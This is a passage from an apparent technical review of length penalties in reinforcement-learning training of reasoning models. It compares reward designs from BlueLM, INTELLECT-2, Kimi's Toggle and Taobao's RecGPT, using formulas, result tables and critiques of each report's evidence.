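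The developers of BlueLM-2.5-3B, a small model for phones and similar devices, penalized length only in correct answers and adjusted the penalty's weight during training. According to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), a penalty that faded too quickly could have made later training unstable. However, they used GRPO, so if they standardized rewards in the usual way, the weight canceled out in groups where every answer was correct.

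### Target lengths that the model did not follow

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tried to give users control over reasoning length. They trained QwQ-32B on math and coding problems with L1-Exact, a penalty for missing a target length. One run used targets from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the main run used targets from 2,000 to 10,000.

The model did not learn to keep to its length targets. Its length penalties fell during training, but much more slowly than in the team's trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The team thinks the runs were too short and says the length term may also have needed more weight.

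The weight on the length term was already substantial at 0.0003 per token, the same as in L1. If the outputs in a group all exceed the target and their lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, the length term has a standard deviation of 0.6, while the standard deviation of the correctness reward cannot exceed 0.5. Too little effective training seems more likely, especially since the team used a low learning rate and strictly limited the size of each update to keep the model stable.

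| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4% | 81.5% |

These scores do not show that the length penalty was harmless. The team tested the model only with the 10,000-token target, because the length training had changed its behavior so little. They attribute the lower IFEval score to training only on math and code. That is plausible, but they had no run without the length penalty, so they could not rule out that it contributed.

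The project also shows that a developer could easily blame a length penalty for a collapse with another cause. Jaghouar and colleagues traced some of their instability to GRPO's clipping rule, which puts no upper limit on a token's probability ratio when the advantage is negative. Another collapse, which occurred at every model size, came from a tool that compiles the training code. The collapse disappeared when they turned the tool off, and they suspected a single faulty component.

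### Models that stop benefiting from more tokens

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that models trained under rigid token budgets often cannot make use of a larger budget later, a problem it calls length-overfitting. They cut their reasoning short even on hard problems where they have plenty of tokens left. Testing at a single length would not reveal this.

Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, alternates between two rewards every fixed number of training steps. With $c$ for correctness as before, $\bar c$ for the group's solve rate, $\theta$ for a threshold and $B$ for the problem's token budget, the reward for a rollout of length $\ell$ is

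$$r=\begin{cases}c\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\bar c<\theta\ \text{or}\ \ell\le B\big] & \text{in the budget phase,}\\ c & \text{in the free phase.}\end{cases}$$

The bracket equals 1 if either condition holds and 0 otherwise. The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct rollouts at the start of training, and it stays fixed afterward. Training therefore stops favoring shorter rollouts for a problem once all of its rollouts fit within the budget.

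Suppose the threshold is 50% and the budget is 4,000 tokens. If three of eight rollouts are correct, all three keep their reward at any length. If six are correct and two of those exceed the budget, those two receive zero reward in the budget phase. After Moonshot's optimizer subtracts the mean reward, each long rollout has an advantage of −0.5 in that phase and +0.25 in the free phase. Toggle still discourages long answers on problems the model usually solves, though less than a constant budget would. On harder problems, long correct answers keep their full reward.

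Moonshot tested Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking, whose base model has about a trillion parameters. Output length fell by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance, and repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. When the team trained only on math and programming, outputs also got shorter on two tests of broader knowledge, with a marginal loss of accuracy.

This is good evidence that moderate shortening is possible in a very large model. It is weaker evidence that the alternation helps, because the team did not report a comparison with a constant budget. Toggle also exempts problems with a low solve rate and does not push for responses shorter than a fixed length, and either feature might explain the result. Moonshot also published no figures for length-overfitting, so its size is unknown.

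### A shopping model that stopped reasoning

The most detailed developer account of a failed penalty is *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. It describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search from recent clicks, searches and purchases. After someone buys a phone, for example, a good prediction might be a case or a charger. The model writes a short reasoning trace and then one search query. Taobao uses this model to train a smaller one that runs on phones and writes no visible reasoning.

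Several predictions can be reasonable, so the reward cannot depend only on matching one right answer. The team based it on how closely a prediction matched the shopper's actual search, how well the shopper's behavior supported it, and how another language model, Qwen3-14B, rated it.

They argue that a fixed penalty fails because a trace can be short or long for good or bad reasons. A trace may be short because the shopper's intention is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular search and ignored the shopper's history. It may be long because it is repetitive, or because it connects purchases in different categories. A fixed penalty rewards both kinds of short trace equally.

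To test this, the team trained the same starting model six times, each time with a different reward but the same prompts, judge and training length. Hard failures in the table include unreadable output, several queries instead of one, and products or brands that the shopper's history does not support.

| Reward | Query quality | Hard failures | Outputs with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
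| Baseline, before this training | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Fixed length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Quality gate and fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Separate budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
| Adaptive penalty strength | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Multiplied penalty and rank protection | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

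At an early checkpoint of the run with the fixed penalty, the median trace was down to 6 tokens and quality was 72.8%, almost as high as the run without a penalty reached by the end. With further training, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and quality fell below the baseline. The team wrote that continued pressure "removes the reasoning phase faster than the policy can preserve Query grounding". If they had stopped at the early checkpoint, they could have reported much shorter traces with almost no loss of quality.

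With the penalty, the queries' score for expression rose from 0.76 to 0.81, but their score for being grounded in the shopper's behavior fell from 0.76 to 0.39. The team's length measure counts only reasoning tokens, not the query, so penalizing the length of the reasoning appears to have made the final answer worse without making it less fluent.

At one point before this run ended, the model wrote just one reasoning token per output. Deleting that token lowered quality by 11 points, but replacing it with the token from another output changed quality by only 0.2 points. The token evidently served as a signal to start the answer and carried no reasoning. Counting outputs that contain a trace can therefore overstate how often a model reasons.

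The runs with the fixed penalty and the quality-only reward were otherwise the same, so this comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than most developer reports are. However, the team reports one result for each reward and does not estimate how much results would vary between repeated runs.

### The quality gate

The remedy applies a length penalty only to outputs that have no hard failures and score above a quality threshold. At least two outputs for the same input must qualify, and their lengths must differ meaningfully. The team then sets a budget $B$ near the lower end of the qualified lengths and penalizes only the excess. In the final version, an output with quality $Q$ and $L$ reasoning tokens earns

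$$Q\,e^{-\lambda C},\qquad C=\frac{\max(0,\,L-B)}{B},$$

with an upper limit on $C$. Outputs that miss the threshold without a hard failure simply earn $Q$, so being short doesn't help them. Hard failures earn −1.

Three invented outputs show the difference. The fixed penalty is 0.01 per token, the quality threshold is 0.6, the budget is 25 tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.3.

| Output | Quality | Reasoning tokens | Reward, fixed penalty | Reward, quality gate |
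|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 0.5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Concise and sound | 0.8 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Long and sound | 0.8 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

With the fixed penalty, the guess scores higher than the long, sound output, and the gate reverses that order. But multiplying the penalty does not guarantee the right order. If $\lambda$ exceeded 0.47 in this example, the guess would again score higher. The team therefore sets a minimum reward for qualified outputs and checks that the length term does not put a clearly worse output above a better one. If the team can't preserve the order, it drops the length term for that group.

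The experiment does not isolate the effect of the gate, which the team calls the essential safeguard. The first gated run also penalized only tokens above a budget instead of every token, and that change alone might have prevented the collapse. Its traces were also much longer than those under the fixed penalty. The later runs are more informative because they kept quality high with traces of only 14 to 24 tokens.

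The same language model judged outputs during training and in the final comparison, so some of the gains may reflect better adaptation to that judge. This concern applies most to the last step, which raised quality by 2.9 points. Adaptation to the judge is less likely to explain why the fixed penalty failed, since the model trained with that penalty also trained on the judge's scores and still did worse.

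A separate experiment supports giving different inputs different budgets. The team gave a model written reasoning and measured how much this improved its predictions of the shopper's actual search, using ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.02 when recent behavior pointed to the answer, but by 0.08 to 0.09 when the model had to relate a purchase to another product or choose between several intentions. The reasoning appears to come from a model that knew the correct search. The team hid the search itself, but the surrounding text may have contained clues, so the measured gains could be too large.

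The final system's average latency on accelerator hardware also fell from 3.00 seconds to 0.76. The team attributes this to a combination of shorter outputs, model compression and faster software, so these figures do not show how much of the drop came from the length penalty.

### Effort settings

Some developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. Reflection AI combined such a setting with a linear length penalty for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kimi (2026) launched Kimi K3 with maximum effort as the default and promised low and high settings later. An effort setting alone does not show how a developer trained the model, since training on truncated traces, as was done for Nemotron Nano 2, can serve a similar purpose.
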